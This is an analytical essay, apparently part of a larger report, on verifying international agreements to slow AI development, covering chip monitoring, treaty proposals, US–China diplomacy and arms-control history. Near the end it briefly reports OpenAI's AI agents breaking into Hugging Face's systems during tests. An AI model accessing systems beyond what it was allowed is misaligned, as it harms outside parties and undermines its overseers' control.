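A technology can also become easier to control. In 1964, the United States and the Soviet Union tried to freeze their numbers of long-range missiles. The Soviets used the same rockets and launch sites for missiles and spacecraft, so the Americans asked for inspections, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s, missiles stood in underground silos, while space rockets had become larger and took off from well-known sites. The Americans stopped demanding inspections, and the two sides agreed on limits. AI could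 similarly become easier to control if engineers found a way to check what a data centre was doing without exposing its secrets.

Vaynman and Volpe suggest limiting behaviour when states can't limit a capability. Governments might promise not to attack one another's power grids with AI, whatever models they own. They could respond to a violation only after the damage was done. That may be tolerable for most cyberattacks, but it's no help against a catastrophe that leaves nobody to respond.

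### When destruction becomes cheap

A treaty among a few governments works only if those governments control the danger. Bostrom asks what would have happened if nuclear weapons had turned out to be easy to make from ordinary materials. Even if the superpowers had agreed to disarm, anyone with a grudge could still have attacked a city with one.

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis by Bostrom* quotes Bostrom's hypothesis that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, police can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing terrible things, states can't reliably solve global coordination problems, and at least some people want to cause destruction. According to *Civilizational vulnerabilities*, he defines devastation as an event at least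 as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population or a fall in world GDP of more than half that lasts over a decade.

The risk that someone uses a destructive capability depends heavily on how many people have it. If each holder has an independent one-in-a-million chance of using it in a given year, the yearly risk that at least one does is one in 200,000 with five holders and 63 percent with a million. Even if society made each of the million ten times less likely to use it, the risk would be almost 10 percent a year.

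Bostrom thinks stabilising a vulnerable world would take far stronger policing and global governance. The surveillance this requires could also help a tyrant hold power forever. The vulnerable world hypothesis may be false, because the cost of defence could fall faster than the cost of attack, as Anthropic hopes it will in software. No cyberattack has come close to Bostrom's threshold for devastation. A pathogen might, and immunising eight billion people would take much longer than patching software.

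Open-weight models are the main reason to take the argument seriously for AI. Their developers publish the numbers that make up the models, so anyone can download, run and alter them. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found in July 2026 that the best of them matched closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier on cyber tasks, down from a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The models' own safeguards hardly hindered the tests. Barry reaches a similar estimate for a newer model, GLM-5.3, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The gap looks smaller for general ability. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro at 93 days behind the frontier on 3 December.

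GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026. If open-weight models stay 4 to 7 months behind closed ones, as AISI estimated, one should match Astra's hacking skills between January and April 2027. That gap may not hold, because AISI's July tests couldn't show whether open models would repeat the large jumps that closed models made in the spring. Still, defenders would be unwise to count on having years to prepare.

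Companies have commercial reasons to publish their models. Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3 in July and three days later stopped accepting new subscribers because it had run out of computing power. Krywko (2026) explains in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that publishing the weights lets other organisations run the model on their own machines, so it can spread further than Moonshot's chips would allow. Customers also benefit, since a hospital can use an open model without sending patients' records to anyone.

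If the leading closed developers waited six months and the open developers didn't, defenders would lose most or all of their current head start. A pact among the leaders therefore has to include the companies just behind them. Few organisations can train a model near the frontier, so this is much easier than policing everyone who might misuse one of the AI models that millions of people can run.

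### Counting chips

Training takes a lot of hardware. Unlike software, chips can't be copied for free, and very few factories can make the most advanced ones. One company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes most of the leading AI chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print their finest circuits.

The Nvidia H100, an AI chip introduced in 2022, can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and perhaps 40 percent of that in real training. By a rough calculation, a training run of 10²⁶ operations, the size at which California's SB 53 starts to apply, would keep about 32,000 of these chips busy for 90 days. With cooling and other equipment, they would draw around 45 megawatts, as much as nearly 40,000 American homes. Almost all of that electricity becomes heat that has to be removed from the building. Newer chips are faster, but the largest training runs have grown too.

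*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that inspectors could ignore most ordinary processors, most consumer graphics chips, and sites too small for a large training run. They could count the chips at the remaining sites and monitor them continuously. Switching those chips off would be the surest way to stop training, but it could be very disruptive, because AI may by then be running critical services. The paper therefore considers ways to prevent large training runs while letting the chips continue with permitted work.

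*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes six layers of verification, so a cheater would have to evade all six. Some depend on security features inside the chips or on separate monitoring devices, and others on people, including whistleblowers. To find hidden data centres, inspectors could study the records of companies that supply the many specialised parts besides chips, examine satellite and infrared images, and visit suspicious sites. At declared sites, cameras could show whether anyone had removed or tampered with the chips. Inspectors could also check the building's design for hidden rooms, as the International Atomic Energy Agency already does at nuclear plants.

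If each of the six layers had an independent 30 percent chance of exposing a violation, together they would have an 88 percent chance of exposing it. Real layers wouldn't be independent, because a government that makes its own chips, controls the sites and frightens potential whistleblowers could weaken several at once. The 30 percent figure is also only an illustration, since many of the devices still need to be built or thoroughly tested.

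### Ways around the inspectors

Better algorithms are perhaps the most serious threat to this approach, because they reduce the computing power needed for a given level of ability. If the amount needed fell by two-thirds every year, a run that needs 32,000 chips today would need about 3,600 in two years and 130 in five. Regulators would have to keep lowering the limit, and it would eventually cover universities and ordinary businesses. They could also try to restrict research on algorithms, but ideas don't give off heat that inspectors could detect, as large data centers do.

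A cheat could also replace the single large site with 32 small ones of 1,000 chips each. Each would draw about 1.4 megawatts, roughly as much as a large hospital. Exchanging data between sites slows training, but researchers are getting better at distributed training. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements* treats this as the core problem with ignoring small sites. Whistleblowers and records of each chip's successive owners could still work, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*.

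Those records have to be very good. If a country has a million advanced chips and inspectors lose track of 1 percent, the missing 10,000 could complete the run of 10²⁶ operations in less than ten months. Chips sold before the agreement began would be especially hard to trace.

A smaller secret site gives inspectors more time. With 1,000 chips, the run would take about eight years. If inspectors had a 10 percent chance of finding the site each month, they would almost certainly find it before the run finished. But a ninefold improvement in algorithms would cut the time to under 11 months, and the chance of finding the site in time would fall to about two-thirds.

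Checking what people do with chips they have declared is even harder. Under Larsen and Dean's proposal to limit capabilities research to 15 percent of a company's computing power, inspectors would have to count the chips and also tell research from service to customers. These are hard to distinguish because a model in reinforcement learning spends much of its time attempting tasks, which uses chips in much the same way as answering a customer's questions. Inspectors could tell them apart by reading the data, but that would expose customers' private information and the company's training methods.

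The dead zone therefore also exists inside the data centre. Vaynman and Volpe left components such as microprocessors out of their study because these aren't weapons in themselves, but they say most of the excluded technologies would rate as hard to distinguish and highly integrated. A device that reported only the kind and amount of work would avoid this problem, provided that both sides trusted it. Building one is an engineering problem, and solving it would make an agreement easier to reach even if nobody learned anything new about alignment.

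None of these checks would do much about models that already exist. Once a developer has published a model's weights, anyone who downloads them can run the model on far fewer chips than it took to train. Controls on computing power can still slow the arrival of new capabilities.

### How good the checking has to be

Wagman (2026) acknowledges in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that perfect verification is impossible. Wagman, who used to lead Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, thinks an agreement can work without trust if cheating is likely enough to be noticed and has consequences serious enough to make it unattractive.

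In the opening section's prisoner's dilemma, a party gets 12 points if it races while its rival holds back, and 10 if both hold back. With a 40 percent chance of detection, a 5-point penalty cancels the gain from cheating. But if racing secretly yields 100 points instead of 12, because the lead decides the whole contest, the penalty would have to be 225 points. A state that had built an obedient superintelligence might be impossible to punish, so inspectors would have to catch it well before it finished. Wagman therefore wants the parties to agree in advance on warning signs, such as an unusual rise in computing use, and to slow down when they see them.

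Warning signs will sometimes be wrong. If each of the six layers independently has a 5 percent chance of raising a false alarm about an honest state, that state will set off at least one alarm 26 percent of the time. If 5 percent of states are cheating and the layers catch 88 percent of them, only about 15 percent of the states that set off an alarm are cheating. Inspectors would need the right to look more closely before anyone retaliated, which is what a state with secrets to protect will be most reluctant to allow, even if it is honest.

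## Whether rival states can agree to slow down

The United States and China will accept inspectors only if both want a slowdown, but each fears that slowing down would give the other a lasting advantage. Wagman writes that if American companies slowed down and Chinese ones didn't, the United States could lose its lead in what may be the most important technology of the century. Beijing likewise worries that American companies would promise to slow down and then carry on in secret.

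This fear makes cooperation difficult even if the race is a stag hunt. In the opening section's table, a state that holds back while its rival races gets 0, and it should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 11 percent likely to do the same. If it expects to lose 50 points instead, because the winner could permanently dictate terms to it, it should hold back only if it thinks its rival is more than 86 percent likely to do so. This is true even though both states would still prefer mutual restraint to any other outcome. Anything that reduces the harm to a state that is betrayed, such as early warning or a chance to catch up, lowers the confidence each side needs.

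The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* criticises the belief that whoever first builds something like AGI wins. The belief may well be wrong, but even a small chance that it is right can make a government fear that a rival will get there first, since a 10 percent chance of losing 500 points is, on average, as bad as a certain loss of 50.

### Chip controls

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales to China of its most advanced AI chips and the machines for making them. The controls give the leader time it could use for safety. By Parrack's figures, a leading American company has a large enough chip advantage to slow down by almost half without losing ground to its Chinese counterpart.

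Amodei wants pacing and chip controls together for this reason. According to Parekh (2026), in *‘All Together Now’ in AI*, Amodei asks for a ban on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment for China, and a crackdown on smuggling, remote access to chips, model theft, and distillation (training one model on another's answers). Amodei puts the window at three to five years. Parekh, who opposes the call to slow down, observes that the safety and export-control agendas have become the same.

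That agenda can look to Beijing like an attempt to freeze the race while China is behind. The United States made a similar offer in 1946, when it proposed international control of atomic energy but wanted to keep its own bombs until the system was working. The Soviet Union, which had no bombs, wanted the American ones destroyed first. The talks failed, and the Soviets tested a bomb in 1949.

Controls also give China a reason to make its own chips. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that Chinese companies were ordering few of Nvidia's H200s, the best chip they can buy with a licence, as they tried to build their own. He thinks they are probably many years behind. If they catch up, the United States will lose its leverage, and inspectors will no longer be able to count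 China's chips as they leave a few foreign factories.

The United States could instead offer chips in return for inspections. *The IAEA Solution* describes a similar bargain, in which the leader shares some technology and the laggard gives up a dangerous one. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* includes chip controls among the issues the two governments need to address. The order of the exchange would be a problem, because each government would want the other to act first.

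On 16 October 2026, China proposed its own export restrictions on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters, according to *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, 2026). The draft exempts technology that is already public. The proposal is another sign that both governments see AI as a strategic asset. It might also make an agreement easier to carry out, since a government that licenses the export of models already has some of the means it would need to hold back a dangerous one.

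### What Trump and Xi have agreed

American and Chinese officials first held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) describes the results as modest. The Americans sent technical experts while the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials, which Brookings calls a mismatch. Later that year, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva channel lapsed when the American administration changed, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

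In May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to resume official talks on AI. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, found it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without such talks.

Xi's visit to Washington in late September produced a U.S.–China Super Intelligence Dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that it wasn't clear which incidents would be serious enough to report, or what each side would tell the other. The White House said both governments had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", but the Chinese statement in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) refers to a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

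The next exchange was due by November. Bessent said beforehand that he expected the two sides to share ways of testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, though it isn't clear that officials also held a separate session of the Dialogue. The result Bessent announced was an agreement between the leaders that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI.

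Bessent's wording is ambiguous. AsiaOne quotes him referring to both "any military decisions" and "major military actions" in the same sentence. An army that lets AI choose targets for individual drones would break the broader version but might comply with the narrower one. Both versions go further than the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons, but neither limits what anyone may build.

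At the same meeting, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, as EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported. Each position serves that country's interests, because a general slowdown sets back the country in the lead more than the one behind. Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the disputes over chips and export controls remained unresolved.

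In an essay on the AI Impacts blog, Grace doubted that access to China's leader was the obstacle to an agreement to slow down, and evidently it isn't. Trump and Xi's meeting in Shenzhen was their third in 2026, and they plan a fourth in Miami in mid-December.

The incident channel could still prevent a war. If American AI agents broke into Chinese power stations as OpenAI's broke into Hugging Face, China might mistake it for a deliberate attack, and a quick call could correct that. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963 for similar reasons and used it during the Six-Day War in 1967. But a government can't report an accident it doesn't know about. In July, OpenAI didn't begin shutting down its tests until six days after Hugging Face had locked the agents out.

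### Amodei's four rungs

The third step of Amodei's September plan is to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, which could take several forms. The table lists these from weakest to strongest, with Parekh's summary of Amodei's estimate of each.

| Agreement | Amodei's estimate | What it requires | What could break it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on using AI for biological weapons | Feasible | Each government polices its own developers | Published models, secret military research |
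| Testing before release through a global standards body | Hard to give teeth | Testers see unreleased models | A government ignores a failed test |
| Speed limit on recursive self-improvement | On the edge of possible | Inspectors can tell how a company uses its newest model | Secret use inside a data centre |
| Full pause | Unlikely soon | Checks on nearly all large-scale computing | One capable holdout |

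The ban is feasible because neither government wants anyone else to have such weapons, and neither gives up much by agreeing. Wagman would also start where the two governments' interests overlap. She thinks Washington and Beijing are unlikely to agree soon on privacy, censorship or military uses of AI, but that they need to agree only on preventing catastrophe.

Testing is harder because the tests are sensitive. To find out whether a model can break into a well-defended network, testers need to know how to do it, and the people who know most work for the two countries' spy agencies. The governments could share methods without sharing the hardest tests, which is roughly what Bessent proposed. Each could then judge its own models better but would learn little about the other's.

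Amodei's model for the speed limit is SALT, the Soviet–American talks that produced limits on long-range missiles in 1972. Each side used satellites to check the other's compliance, and both promised not to interfere with each other's satellites. SALT limited missile launchers, which satellites could count. Both sides then put more warheads on each missile, so their arsenals kept growing. A limit on self-improvement could fail in the same way if it covered only the uses of AI that inspectors can see.

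A state would also gain far more by cheating on an AI slowdown than by cheating on a missile limit. The agreement allowed the Soviet Union about 1,600 land-based missiles, so another 50 would have added 3 percent and changed very little. But if letting AI improve itself doubled the pace of progress, a state that did this secretly for a year would make two years' progress while its rival made one, and its better AI might then speed up its progress further.

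### A treaty to stop

MIRI's technical governance team published a draft treaty in November 2025 for people who think milder measures are too weak. Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴. The limit is a hundredth of the level at which California's SB 53 begins to apply. Training GPT-4, released in 2023, probably took about 20 times the limit. People could keep using existing models.

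Owners would have to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. By the rough figures in the previous section, such a cluster would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations, so a slightly smaller, unregistered one would not be much of a threat at first, but it would gradually become one as algorithms improved. MIRI therefore wants to ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify. This ban may be the most fragile part of the plan, because a few people with a whiteboard can do some of that research, and inspectors would have to monitor scientists' ideas as well as their computers.

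The treaty might have to last for decades, and other countries would have to join or face pressure. *A Narrow Path*, which *Local detours on a narrow path* examines, proposes a 20-year moratorium on the most powerful models. No government is close to accepting the treaty or the moratorium. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues that political will could change dramatically once AI starts to transform the world, but warns that some attempts at restraint could do more harm than good.

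One dispute is about who should move first. Lifland thinks the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If the talks failed and China's leaders seemed determined to race, he would have American developers resume as slowly as they could without losing. Amodei still opposes any pause.

History gives some support to both. In June 1963, President Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did likewise, and the two superpowers and Britain signed a treaty eight weeks later. In 1985, the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev stopped all Soviet nuclear tests, but the Americans kept testing, and he resumed testing after about 18 months. Kennedy was helped by the Cuban missile crisis, which had terrified both governments in October 1962. *How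 could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) likewise sets its slowdown scenario after a warning shot.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe how states could restrain each other without a treaty. If one state tries to dominate the others with AI, its rivals sabotage its project. They could begin by spying on it and secretly spoiling its training runs, then attack the power supply or cooling systems, and finally bomb the data centres. A state that expects this has little reason to try for dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues call the situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War, and think it already roughly describes relations between the great powers.

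In the suicide-region model, a player can only deploy first or let its rival do so. The model leaves out sabotage, which a state that fears its rival's project could choose instead of building its own.

The threat works only if each state can see what its rivals are doing, damage it, and do so without starting a war. Suppose a rival's project has a probability p of succeeding, at a cost of L to everyone else, and that a successful attack on it has a probability r of starting a war that costs W. Attacking is better than waiting if

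pL > rW.

If a war would be as bad as losing the race, a state should attack whenever p is greater than r. A state that puts p at 30 percent and r at 10 percent will therefore attack. But its rival may know that it is only training a commercial model and put p at 1 percent, so it will see the attack as an unprovoked act of war. A bid for superintelligence might be harder to recognize than a nuclear explosion because it could look like ordinary business, such as an unusually large order for chips.

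Small attacks are less likely to start a war but also achieve less. Around 2010, the computer worm Stuxnet destroyed roughly 1,000 of Iran's uranium centrifuges, but Iran replaced them and kept enriching. A more violent attack can lead the target to hide its work. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer found that Iraq responded with a larger, secret weapons programme. AI developers who expected sabotage could likewise spread their computing over many protected sites.

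Sabotage also does little to stop gradual progress. If each new model is only slightly better than the last, no single step is worth a war, and both countries could reach superintelligence without either making an obvious bid for it.

MIRI's treaty also relies on force, since it would let members use cyberattacks or military action against a state about to build superintelligence. But it would at least define the forbidden activity in advance, and inspections would let an honest state prove its innocence.

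### Technologies that people have held back

Grace's *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) lists valuable technologies that have been held back, including human cloning, nuclear power, genetically modified food and geoengineering. According to Grace, American regulators blocked human trials of a vaccine against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacterium kills about 500,000 people a year. Her list is good evidence that a technology can be stopped despite its commercial or medical value, contrary to what people often say about AI. But treaties between rivals are a better test of whether states could agree to slow down, because countries gave up most of the technologies on her list for their own reasons, and a country without genetically modified food doesn't fear conquest by a country that has it.

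In the 1987 Montreal Protocol, governments agreed to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century, and they later decided to phase them out. Each country reports its production, members restrict trade with non-members, and richer countries help poorer ones pay for substitutes. Scientists can also help detect violations by measuring CFCs in the air. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years. Others traced much of the increase to eastern China, and the emissions then fell.

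The essay for newcomers in the opening section compared AI to CFCs, but the economics are very different. *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, quotes official American estimates that the Montreal Protocol would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring it benefits of about $3.6 trillion, mostly from fewer skin cancers. If the United States had acted alone, the benefits would still have been about $1.4 trillion, or 65 times the cost, so it hardly faced a coordination problem. Chemical companies could also sell substitutes for CFCs, whereas nobody has a substitute for superintelligence that offers the same military and economic power.

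In 1958, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons, though no treaty required it. The Soviets resumed in 1961, and within two months they had set off the largest bomb in history. A 1963 treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which other countries could detect from a distance. It left out underground tests because the Americans wanted seven inspections a year and the Soviets would allow no more than three. Both superpowers carried out more tests after the treaty than before it.

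The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions and has a worldwide network of sensors to detect them. It has never entered into force, partly because the United States and China haven't ratified it, yet between 1999 and 2025 only North Korea openly tested a weapon. The main nuclear powers could stop testing because they already had reliable bombs and computers that could simulate explosions. AI developers, by contrast, still have to build a much more capable model to learn what it would do, and no one can detect from thousands of miles away what a company has trained.

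**Non-proliferation.** President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, most countries agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons in return for help with nuclear energy and a promise that the nuclear powers would work towards disarmament. Inspectors check their nuclear materials. Iraq nevertheless hid a weapons programme from the inspectors until 1991. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

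The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is the most encouraging case for anyone who wants to stop dangerous AI from spreading to more countries. It is much less encouraging about restraining the countries that lead in AI, since the five recognised nuclear powers gave up very little. The United States and China might similarly find it easier to agree that nobody else should build superintelligence than to agree not to build it themselves. Many of the countries that gave up the bomb also had a nuclear-armed ally committed to defending them, and it is hard to imagine who could offer China such a guarantee.

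President Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, before the Biological Weapons Convention existed. The United States gave up little, because his advisers thought the weapons unreliable and the country had nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union signed the convention in 1972 and soon began a huge expansion of its own programme, much of it inside a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. Tens of thousands of people worked on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, whose deaths the government blamed on bad meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist defected in 1989.

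The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors, and many Soviet officials assumed that the Americans were cheating too. AI work is as easy to disguise as biological research, but the rewards for cheating could be much greater. The Soviet Union cheated for almost two decades without gaining a decisive advantage, whereas a state that cheated on an AI agreement might gain one in two years.

**Asilomar.** In July 1974, the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists worldwide to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. They feared the experiments might accidentally create a dangerous microbe. As far as anyone knows, scientists complied. The following February, about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and replaced the moratorium with safety rules that were stricter for riskier experiments. Nobody inspected laboratories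 during the pause, but biologists knew what their colleagues were working on, and the US government could later withhold money from anyone who broke the rules.

Like the AI developers who signed *Pacing the Frontier*, the biologists warned about their own work before it had hurt anyone. But they gave up only some experiments, for about seven months, and the first big biotechnology company didn't exist yet. A pause among scientists can also do little to stop a state that intends to go ahead. While Western biologists were debating how to contain recombinant DNA, Soviet biologists were starting to use it to make weapons.

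The closest precedent for an agreement on AI may be the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up nearly all defences against long-range missiles. Each would have liked to be invulnerable, but they feared that if one side built defences, the other would build more missiles, or one of them would be tempted to strike first. The treaty lasted 30 years, until the United States withdrew.

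It helped that neither side could yet build an effective missile shield and that their missile forces were roughly equal. Violations were also slow and easy to see. In 1983, American satellites spotted a forbidden radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk. The Soviets denied the violation for six years and then agreed to tear the radar down. The long dispute did not endanger Americans because the radar was unfinished. If inspectors found a secret project whose AI was already improving itself, the two governments might have only a few months to settle the dispute.
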